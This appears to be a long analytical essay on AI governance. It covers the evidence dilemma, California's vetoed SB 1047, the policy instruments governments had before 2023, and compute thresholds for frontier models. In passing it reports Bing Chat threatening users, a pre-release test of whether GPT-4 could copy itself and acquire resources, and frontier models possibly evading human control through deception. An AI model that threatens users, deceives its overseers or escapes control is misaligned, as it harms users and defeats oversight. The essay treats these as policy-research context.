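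Some of the difficulty is that different parts of government accept different kinds of evidence. Health officials usually want clinical trials or observations of patients, while finance ministries routinely act on economic models of events that have not happened. A finance minister who raised interest in AI safety because of an economic model would be following normal practice in finance, but would not meet the standard that health officials usually apply.

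### Why the evidence may not come by itself

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but argue that a government that demands too much of it before acting will end up with less. Companies hold much of the information officials need and gain nothing by publishing it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause.

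Companies also have a legal reason to avoid learning about dangers. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help the other side in court. A firm that looks for dangers and writes them down can therefore be worse off than one that does not look. In the worked example, the government expected conclusive evidence within five years. If developers have no duty to collect it, officials may know no more after five years than they did at the start.

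A long run without accidents can mislead as well. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. But those warnings were evidence, so the case is closer to an organisation ignoring evidence than to one lacking it.

### Whether tobacco and fossil fuels are good comparisons

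Casper and colleagues see a pattern in earlier disputes, in which industries facing regulation funded research, stressed its uncertainties and called for more of it. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

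Tobacco is a poor comparison with AI before 2023, because a doctor who asked for evidence of smoking's harms in 1965 could already find it. Smokers had been dying of lung cancer for decades, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking was a cause. Nobody had such evidence of an AI catastrophe when officials asked for it in 2020.

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk. By 1990 scientists had measured the rise in carbon dioxide and could see that the world was warming, but most of the damage lay ahead and they had to predict it from models. However, those models used well-tested physics, and no comparable theory links an AI model's size or training to the chance that it will escape control.

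The two histories therefore show that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that it was one in the case of AI, because an honest official and a cynical lobbyist would both have pointed out in 2020 that there had been no catastrophe. The difference between them shows in how each responds once some evidence arrives. In 2021 the European Commission cited documented cases of harm to fundamental rights. Jacob Helberg, an adviser on technology and geopolitics, later called regulation "a solution in search of a problem" and said that there had not been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI.

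Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 article on evidence-based policy had ties to companies that regulation might affect, which the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research. In October 2024 the signatories added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but they did not name the companies. Readers should have been told about these ties, though the ties do not make the argument for a high standard of evidence wrong.

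### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

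Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom not to sign the bill. In a letter quoted by Casper and colleagues, they wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause such harm. They criticised the bill's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and, in the same sentence, raised a concern about American competitiveness. The letter fits both explanations of earlier inaction, because its signatories thought that the evidence was missing and that the bill would hurt an industry they valued.

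Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He asked for practices "rooted in science and fact" and objected that the bill selected models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. Yet he also wrote, as quoted by Transformer, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Neither he nor the British paper of 2022 specified what evidence short of a catastrophe would be enough.

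Transformer describes a way to fill the gap, the "if-then commitment", which the researcher Holden Karnofsky has helped to develop. A company or government decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. For instance, if a model could replace an expert adviser on building biological weapons, its developer could release it only after making sure that a determined user would fail to get that advice. Until a model shows the ability, the developer only has to make a plan and test its models. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on the safeguard. According to Transformer, SB 1047 was similar because it would have required companies to write such commitments and keep them, but let the companies decide what the commitments contained.

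These commitments depend on someone thinking of the dangerous ability first. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", and a list of triggers can have the same problem. They also discuss a RAND exercise in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to the teams' plans. That is useful evidence about those models and teams, but Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same people might later find a deadlier weapon or a different way to use the models.

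After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, who published it in June 2025. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had signed the 2024 article that called for a high evidentiary standard. The group accepted modelling, simulation and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave as evidence, alongside observed harm. It noted that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. This comparison makes AI forecasts seem more reliable than they are, because the physics of a nuclear explosion is far better understood than the behaviour of a future model. The group recommended public disclosure of safety practices, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents. State legislators drew on similar ideas in laws passed in 2025 and 2026.

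The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. The January 2025 edition, written by 96 experts, describes two partial remedies: agreeing in advance on measures that new evidence of danger would trigger, and requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The second shifts the burden of proof to developers, who are best able to meet it.

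### Who brings evidence to regulators

One might expect companies that ask for evidence-based policy to supply a good deal of evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from US federal agencies. They used a language model to extract every citation, checked the results against hand-annotated documents, and compared groups of commenters, controlling for comment length.

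Government bodies, universities, civil-society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a "potential delay tactic".

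The finding does not fully support the conclusion. The researchers did not record what each comment asked for, so the companies that demanded evidence may not be the ones that cited little. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited plenty of law and government material, and some firms may leave such citations to them. The number of citations also does not measure their quality. The study is evidence against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in written comments.

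Tran and colleagues also found that 41.9% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not passed peer review when the comment arrived. All types of commenter relied on them. A regulator who accepted only peer-reviewed work would therefore lose more than two-fifths of the research that people submit, and would often be reading about models that developers had already replaced.

### Rules that restrict and rules that collect information

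Much of the dispute depends on which kind of rule a government is considering. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Scientific uncertainty can justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to adopt the labelling rule sooner, because the rule produces some of the missing information.

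"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 process goals that would help governments learn about AI. A government could set up an institute to study the risks and require developers to register their most capable models, assess the dangers, let outsiders do the same, and describe their security and shutdown procedures. It could also require developers to report serious incidents and protect employees who reveal violations. Officials could take all these steps before settling which risks are real.

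In the worked example, the reporting duty needed only a 0.5% probability that the danger was real, a tenth of what the safety rule needed. The exact figure depends on invented costs, but the reporting duty would still need the lower probability under most other cost assumptions. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, because the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is fair for registration but too generous for the whole list, which includes independent assessments and a power for courts to compare one developer's safety records with another's. A company that expects such a comparison will change what it builds, so the process rule starts to restrict development as well.

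Most of the duties in SB 1047 concerned plans, tests and audits, but its bar on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was a restriction. Lofgren and Newsom judged the whole bill by a standard that suits restrictions. Their response to a narrower bill, limited to disclosure, would have shown more clearly whether their concern was really about evidence.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their list of 15 measures. The EU had fully adopted nine. The United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, an institute to study AI. Several of the other measures need little more than a form and an office to receive it.

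Before 2023, none of the three governments required developers to register their most capable models, share safety test results or report failures. The British promise to monitor the long-term risk placed no duty on any company. The uncertainty of the time was a fair reason to hold back from costly restrictions, but it did not justify failing to ask GPT-3's developers what they had tested for, which officials had more than two years to do after its release.

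## Which policy instruments were available before 2023

In October 2016 the White House's National Science and Technology Council wrote that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near and medium term whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of mental work, and the fear is that people could not control it. The council said the government should tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, and fund research on more distant ones.

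If this was correct, the dispute over evidence did not matter. An option that is best whether or not the danger is real is best however likely the danger is, so nobody has to estimate the probability.

Whether the argument works depends on which options officials compare. Suppose that a government can do nothing, which scores 0 in both cases, or run a programme of present-day safety work and long-term research. The programme scores 10 if the fears are unjustified, because it fixes some current problems, and 20 if they are justified. It beats doing nothing either way. Now add a third option, the same programme plus a licence for the developers of the most capable systems. This scores 4 if the fears are unjustified, because the licence delays useful products, and 100 if they are justified. (The scores are invented.)

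| Options on the list | Best choice if the fears are unjustified | Best choice if the fears are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or the programme | Programme | Programme |
| Nothing, the programme, or the programme with a licence | Programme | Programme with a licence |

With the licence on the list, the right choice depends on the probability p that the fears are justified. The licence is worth adding if

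100p + 4(1 − p) > 20p + 10(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 7%. Even if research is the only option, the probability affects how much to spend on it. A government that put the chance of disaster at 10% would have reason to fund far more safety research than one that put it at 0.01%.

The argument is more convincing as a claim about timing. The National Science and Technology Council thought general AI was at least decades away, and licensing systems that nobody can build yet achieves little. Officials could keep their existing policies for now, watch for signs of general AI, and change course if they saw any. President Obama took this view in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted. He saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching, and expected later generations to "see it coming and figure it out". The plan works only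 if somebody keeps watch and a suitable policy is ready when the signs appear.

### The options on the list in 2016

Wright and Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report*, counted 23 recommendations from the White House, three of which were about monitoring AI progress. An interagency group would track progress towards a list of milestones and report to senior officials, and the government would monitor AI in other countries. Companies should keep the government informed of their general progress and say whether they expected to reach a milestone soon. Their reporting would be voluntary, even though the National Science and Technology Council warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and harder to monitor.

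Researchers at the White House workshops suggested three kinds of milestone. The first was a system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as all routine housecleaning. The second was a single method that could do the work of several specialised ones. The third was a solution to a known technical obstacle, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to a new one. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn to write poetry in Russian.

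By 2020 GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write verse, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. An official reading the 2016 list of milestones could have concluded that transfer learning had been achieved, while a colleague could have objected that GPT-3 made frequent mistakes and could not clean a house. The milestones had no numerical thresholds to settle the disagreement, and reaching one did not oblige anybody to act. The administration that wrote the list left office three months after publishing it.

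Judging by the 14 of 161 submissions that MIRI excerpted, officials do not seem to have turned down many proposals for tougher measures. The people most worried about advanced AI mainly asked for research money. Besides research on interruption, the Future of Humanity Institute proposed work on supervising systems when feedback is scarce, stopping them from gaming their rewards, and enabling them to infer what people want from their imperfect behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from new technology, asked for more funding for many safety topics. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, recommended "against broad regulatory interventions" because experts were so uncertain about AI's future and the research could soon save lives.

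Sceptics also opposed restrictions, for different reasons. The Niskanen Center, which wanted a "quantifiable risk" before officials used alarming language, suggested that the government promote consumer education. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI "fundamentally misunderstand" the technology. Hardly anyone MIRI quoted, on either side, asked for a restriction. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence came closest, suggesting limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions. MIRI chose passages about safety and long-term outcomes, so other submissions may have asked for restrictions on other grounds.

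Some proposals for more government action came from outside the consultation. Baum (2016), in a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published six days before the White House report, also argued that the same actions would reduce both near-term and long-term dangers. The actions he listed included AI-specific regulation, but he did not say what the rules should require. He thought governments had "little capacity to make smart policy" because computer scientists rarely worked with officials, companies paid experts well, and many in the technology industry held the libertarian view that less regulation is always better.

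In November 2016 Hibbard complained that the White House's recommendations on openness were weak. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to look for powerful AI systems around the world, as it does for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The first proposal would have exposed companies' trade secrets, so whether it was justified depended on how dangerous AI was. If the White House had included that proposal among its options, it could not have claimed that the level of danger made almost no difference to policy.

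### Five parts of a usable instrument

Hibbard did not define "advanced" or "powerful" systems, so an official could not have turned his proposals into rules as they stood. A rule needs five parts before a government can use it. The American rule for small commercial drones, which the National Science and Technology Council described in the same 2016 report, has all of them:

- **An identifiable object:** a drone that weighs less than 55 pounds.
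- **A measurable trigger:** a flight above 400 feet, after dark or over people.
- **A responsible party:** the operator, who must hold a licence and keep the drone in sight.
- **A legal power:** the Federal Aviation Administration's authority over American airspace.
- **A way to check compliance:** an inspector can watch the flight and ask for the licence.

The aviation agency planned to relax these limits as experience and data showed how to do so safely. It was therefore willing to restrict a new technology first and gather evidence afterwards, although it already knew that a falling aircraft could injure or kill people on the ground.

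The table shows how the main proposals for AI from 2014 to 2022 score on the five-part test. The scores are judgements of how complete each proposal was by the end of 2022. For a grant, the object is a research project and the trigger is an approved application.

| Proposal | Object | Trigger | Responsible party | Legal power | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research grants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
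| Expert commissions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State monitoring of AI progress | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Licensing of developers | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Treaty on general AI | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Limits on compute | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Governments already awarded research grants and appointed expert commissions. In 2018, for example, the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Monitoring was more limited because officials could read published research but had no general power to demand unpublished results from a company.

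Incident reporting worked in aviation, where companies across the industry shared safety data. Carmakers had no comparable system. The National Science and Technology Council noted that the automotive industry reported only fatal accidents consistently, and it asked the Department of Transportation to work on better sharing. A reporting duty could have covered self-driving cars easily, because crashes are obvious, but a duty covering language models would have been harder to write. If a model gives a user dangerous advice that the user ignores, it is unclear whether that counts as a reportable incident.

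Licensing has the lowest score in the table. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, introduced an interview with an AI policy researcher by asking who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy, which was still an open question. A government that wanted to license dangerous systems had no agreed definition of one and no test for whether a particular model qualified.

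Legislators often pass laws with vague terms and leave an agency to fill in the details, so this test could seem too strict. In 2016, the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed that Congress create an agency to define AI and certify systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would face limited liability for harm, while makers of uncertified ones would be liable even if they had not been careless. Scherer's plan had a responsible party and a clear incentive, and Congress could have supplied the legal power. But the agency would still have needed a test for loss of control, and nobody in 2016 knew how to write one. His plan therefore shows that a general framework for AI safety was available, but not that officials could have used it against catastrophic risk in particular.

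Definitions also made it harder to design effective treaties. The British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous weapons system partly by its ability to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, pointed out that no system in research or development could meet this definition, so a treaty based on it would have covered nothing. They proposed a narrower agreement under which states would keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Its scope and parties would have been clear, but states could not easily have inspected one another's command systems.

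Limits on compute were the most complete of the restrictive proposals, because engineers can count the operations used to train a model. But no government had set the number of operations above which a training run would need permission.

### What advocates said about their own proposals

Some advocates of government action on catastrophic AI risk acknowledged that they had few policies to propose. In September 2017 Carrick Flynn, who managed the Future of Humanity Institute's programme on AI strategy, wrote in an essay that most work on implementing policy had to wait for basic research. He counted only three or four recommendations that advocates could safely make to governments: fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, avoid an arms race and, more tentatively, set up joint research projects between countries. He did not know whether governments should tighten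 or loosen intellectual property law, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents, and he warned that a mistaken law would be hard to reverse. Flynn has since said he no longer endorses the essay.

Some people who shared his concern thought even then that waiting was a mistake. They argued that other groups would propose policies in the meantime, and that officials would come to rely on whoever had advised them first. This was a good objection, because the AI policies that governments went on to write mostly reflected other people's priorities.

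*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) offered "policy desiderata", considerations that should carry extra weight in long-term AI policy. A minister could have used these to compare two draft laws, but they did not provide the text of a law.

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, reported that leaders of governments and companies were "asking for policy guidance" while scholarly attention remained "negligible". He listed what the world would need to know if a leading laboratory expected to develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months. The list included how to build such a system safely, which plans for releasing it would turn out well, and what international arrangements would prevent a race. He divided the research into the technical landscape, politics and ideal governance. In later slides, Dafoe (2019) added a fourth heading, policy, which he described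 as turning long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions".

Very few people were available to do this work. GovAI, the Oxford group that Dafoe led, had a core team of five full-time researchers in 2018. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) still called the field new and relatively neglected.

Uncertainty about the effects of policies was a constraint, as was money. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the American funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that he often could not tell whether a policy would help or do harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called this problem "sign uncertainty". In his example, a grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth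 40 units on average. If it also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, its value falls to 20 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). Muehlhauser added in a note that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of policy goals to pursue.

These statements are strong evidence for the instrument claim, because Flynn, Dafoe and Muehlhauser wanted more action and had no reason to understate what governments could do. Flynn and Muehlhauser were also writing mainly for people who shared their concern, so they did not need to sound moderate to officials. But all three belonged to a small circle of researchers and funders, which did not take up ideas that Scherer and Hibbard had proposed. The lack of a proposal that satisfied the three therefore does not quite mean that there were no proposals.

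The field was more developed by 2023. *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review, sorted the research into work on the problem, work on the available options, and concrete proposals, but still described the field as lacking clarity about its research programmes.

### Why problems without solutions stay off the agenda

Political scientists had long expected governments to neglect problems that nobody knows how to solve. In *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979), Aaron Wildavsky argued that people treat a difficulty as a policy problem only if they think they can do something about it. Death from old age, for example, does more harm than most problems ministers discuss, but no ministry has a plan to end it.

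On a strict reading, Wildavsky's account does not fit AI, because governments did discuss catastrophic risk. The White House wrote about it in 2016, and the British government promised in 2021 to assess it. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) fits better. Kingdon distinguished the list of subjects officials pay attention to from the shorter list of those they are about to decide on. A subject can get onto the first list because it is alarming. It usually reaches the second only when there is a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood at the same time. Such moments are short, so somebody must have the proposal ready beforehand.

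The American response to the break-up of the Soviet Union shows how this can happen. In 1991 the Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and officials feared that some would reach terrorists or hostile states. Ash Carter and others had studied the problem with money from two foundations. Carter presented the study to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose staff were already working on a similar scheme, and stayed after the meeting to draft a law with them. By Nunn's account, the senators built a consensus within three to four weeks. The law paid for former Soviet states to dismantle weapons, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy presented this as an example of how much technology policy can achieve, but cautioned that the risks from AI may be quite different. One difference is that Carter could count warheads and knew how to dismantle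 them.

Kingdon's account only partly supports the procedural explanation. He found that specialists drop proposals that are technically unworkable, too expensive or at odds with the values of the people who must approve them. A licence for AI developers could have failed for the last reason before anyone worked out the details. If specialists expected ministers to reject any restriction on a favoured industry, they had little incentive to draft one, and ideology was partly responsible for the shortage of instruments. This was probably not the main reason, since the advocates themselves said they doubted that restrictions would work at all.

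David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can redirect it cheaply but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that change is slow and expensive. Cities, for example, had spread out to suit cars before anyone measured what car exhaust did to health.

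The dilemma is a problem for the White House's plan to wait for signs of general AI, because by then companies might have built AI into much of the economy. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which favours measures that a government can start small and later expand or drop, such as monitoring. The dilemma does not show that the White House should have imposed a licence in 2016, since a badly designed one could have been hard to repeal once companies and regulators had adapted to it.

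### The measures that were cheap and ready

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Officials would then notice dangerous abilities sooner and depend less on companies for information. Whittlestone and Clark suggested pilot projects, so a government could have tried the idea before committing much money.

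Whittlestone also contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in June 2021. In it, Ord and colleagues gave the British government yearly cost estimates for four measures:

| Measure | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Track and forecast progress in AI research | £600,000 |
| Bring technical AI experts into Parliament and the civil service | £1.5 million |
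| Stress-test the security of computer and AI systems throughout their lives | £200,000 |
| Provide free computing power for socially useful AI and safety research | £35 million |

The four measures total £37.3 million a year, of which the first three account for £2.3 million. On the earlier British break-even calculation, with a benefit 30 years away, a year's spending on all four would need to lower the probability of catastrophe by less than one in a million to break even. The estimates came from people campaigning for the measures, and programmes often cost more than their supporters expect. But even at ten times the estimate, the first three would have cost £23 million a year, and Britain had announced an AI Sector Deal worth nearly £1 billion.

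The measures were also specific, and none required a definition of general AI or power over private companies. The monitoring team could have worked inside the Alan Turing Institute or the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that already did some monitoring. The scheme for experts would have followed TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists in Congress. For the stress tests, the government would have employed friendly hackers to attack its own systems during development, while in use and before they were retired.

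Ord and colleagues did not propose any licence or limit for companies that developed AI. But in the chapter on biological risks, they wanted the government to regulate DNA-making machines and require companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous pathogens. The biological proposal passes most of the five-part test. Its object is an order for DNA, its trigger is a match with a dangerous sequence, and the company that fills the order is responsible. It also had a legal precedent, since exporters of desktop DNA machines already needed a licence on biosecurity grounds.

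The two chapters had different specialist contributors but the same three lead authors. They were willing to regulate an industry, and Ord thought AI was more dangerous than biotechnology. The most likely reason they proposed no similar rule for AI is that nobody had an AI equivalent of the list of dangerous sequences. They may also have expected the government to refuse because it was so keen on AI, although it was keen on biotechnology too.

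### Which instruments were missing and which were unused

At the end of 2022, governments lacked a usable licence for dangerous AI systems, a limit on training runs and a treaty on general AI, so the claim that policy instruments were unavailable is right about these three. All of them needed a way to tell a dangerous system from a harmless one, which neither officials nor the advocates had.

Governments would have needed new laws to make developers report serious incidents, or register large models and describe their safety tests. Legislators would have had to decide which models to cover, but a rough definition would have been enough, because including a harmless model by mistake would have done little damage. Officials could have drafted a definition by 2021, using GPT-3 as an example. In the meantime, they could have sent developers a list of questions without any new legal power, as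 the White House had more or less suggested in 2016.

Governments could have monitored AI, hired technical staff and funded safety research throughout this period, but they did only a little of each. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation followed developments in AI, and British research fellowships paid for some work on safety. Ord and colleagues judged in 2021 that officials often discussed bias and transparency but put very few resources into the full range of dangers that safety researchers had identified. A simple explanation is that most officials thought the danger was remote and other work was more urgent. A shortage of instruments cannot explain the limited action, and neither can a wish to protect the AI industry, because a monitoring team costs companies nothing and they would have gained from free computing power.

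Using the available policy instruments might have helped governments develop some of the missing ones. A licence needs a measurable trigger, and a team that had spent five years testing AI systems would have been well placed to propose one. The White House had a starting point in its 2016 list of milestones. It could have paid researchers to turn "broader, less structured tasks" into scored tests, using part of a federal budget for unclassified AI research that was already about $1.1 billion a year. The tests might have failed to capture what makes a system dangerous, and officials might have ignored the results. But the lack of a trigger by 2022 resulted partly from earlier decisions not to look for one.

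## How computing power and frontier models gave governments something to act on

At the end of 2022, no government had a rule that separated potentially catastrophic AI systems from harmless ones. Ten months later the United States had a rough one, under which developers had to report any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The rule was based on compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers usually count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

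### Why chips are easier to control than code

A government that wants to influence who builds powerful AI could try to control the data, the algorithms, the researchers or the chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are a better target because governments can detect them, count them and keep people from using them, and because very few companies make them.

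Large AI data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. In 2023 there were only about 140 data centres in the size class developers used to train models such as GPT-4. Whoever holds a chip can cut off its other users, and two customers can't use the same processing time.

The supply chain is also narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Outside China, most developers who rent chips do so from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A government with influence over any of these companies can affect AI developers in many countries.

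Control over chips matters because more compute generally makes language models better, which has led developers to spend more on it. The compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

Sastry and colleagues also explain why a government might want to intervene during training rather than regulate only the use of AI, as the British paper of 2022 proposed. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training the model, so copies are hard to find, and the model may be on thousands of computers by the time a regulator sees a dangerous use. Thieves can also steal a model before its developer releases it, and a company can cause harm with a model it uses only internally.

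This kind of oversight has practical limits. A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not what its computers are doing, and most large data centres contain ordinary hardware. To find out whether a customer is training AI, a government needs reports from the data centre's owner, which raises concerns about privacy and trade secrets.

### How to count the operations

Developers can estimate the compute for a language model before they start training it:

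training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, FLOP. This is nine times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and just below the American threshold of 10^26. The table compares this model with three other cases, including one from the European Commission's guidelines, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

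| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's "Model A" | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Invented model | 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 |
| Invented model with more data | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 |

A second way to count operations is to start from the chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, 10,000 of them would take about a year to reach 10^26, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company can make this estimate from its own records without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

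Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP. They assume a low rental price for chips and leave out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. A threshold at either level therefore exempts most universities and start-ups, though the cost of compute is falling.

### What frontier models added

A count of operations can identify large models, but it is not a reason to regulate them. The reason came from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic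 cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

These capabilities are more specific than the general intelligence that officials had discussed in 2016, and testers can look for some of them in an existing product. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. The group found it ineffective at this. The result was reassuring, and the exercise also showed that a version of the old worry about loss of control could be tested.

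Governments also had only a few frontier model companies to deal with, because few developers could pay for the largest training runs, and officials knew who those developers were.

Anderljung and colleagues describe three problems that ordinary product rules would miss. First, abilities can appear unexpectedly. Users found, for example, that a model solves more problems if they ask it to reason step by step. Second, developers struggle to make a released model refuse every harmful request, because people keep finding ways around the safeguards. Third, models spread quickly. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted copies on several websites.

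They proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and ways to enforce compliance. They considered licences suitable only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested a danger of large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate. American law already had precedents for regulation during development. Builders need a special certificate before they can test experimental aircraft, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

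The authority that regulates germs works from a list of dangerous ones, but Anderljung and colleagues conceded that there was no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities in AI. They also conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to use in regulation. They suggested starting with training compute, and in a footnote they gave a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which was probably more than had been used to train any model so far.

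The five-part test of a usable instrument shows how much had changed by the end of 2023:

| Part | A duty to report | A licence to train or release |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable object | A model above a set amount of compute | The same |
| Measurable trigger | A training run above that amount | Compute could show who must apply, but no agreed test showed whom to refuse |
| Responsible party | The developer | The developer |
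| Legal power | Available in the United States under existing law | New legislation needed |
| Way to check | Chip counts, cloud records, developers' test results | The same, plus danger tests that were still unfinished |

Computing power therefore supplied most of what a reporting duty had lacked. A licensing authority could use it to decide who must apply, but not which applications to refuse.

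Licensing also had political opponents. Sastry and colleagues report objections that it could shut out competitors and let large companies shape the rules in their own favour. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, which gave critics a reason to suspect the proposal, although the paper notes that its contributors did not necessarily agree with all of it.

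### The chip export controls of October 2022

The American government restricted AI chips before anyone set a threshold for models. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two rules on exports to China. The rules amended existing export regulations, so Congress did not have to pass a new law. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022), companies needed a licence to send certain advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The rules also covered some goods made outside the United States with American technology.

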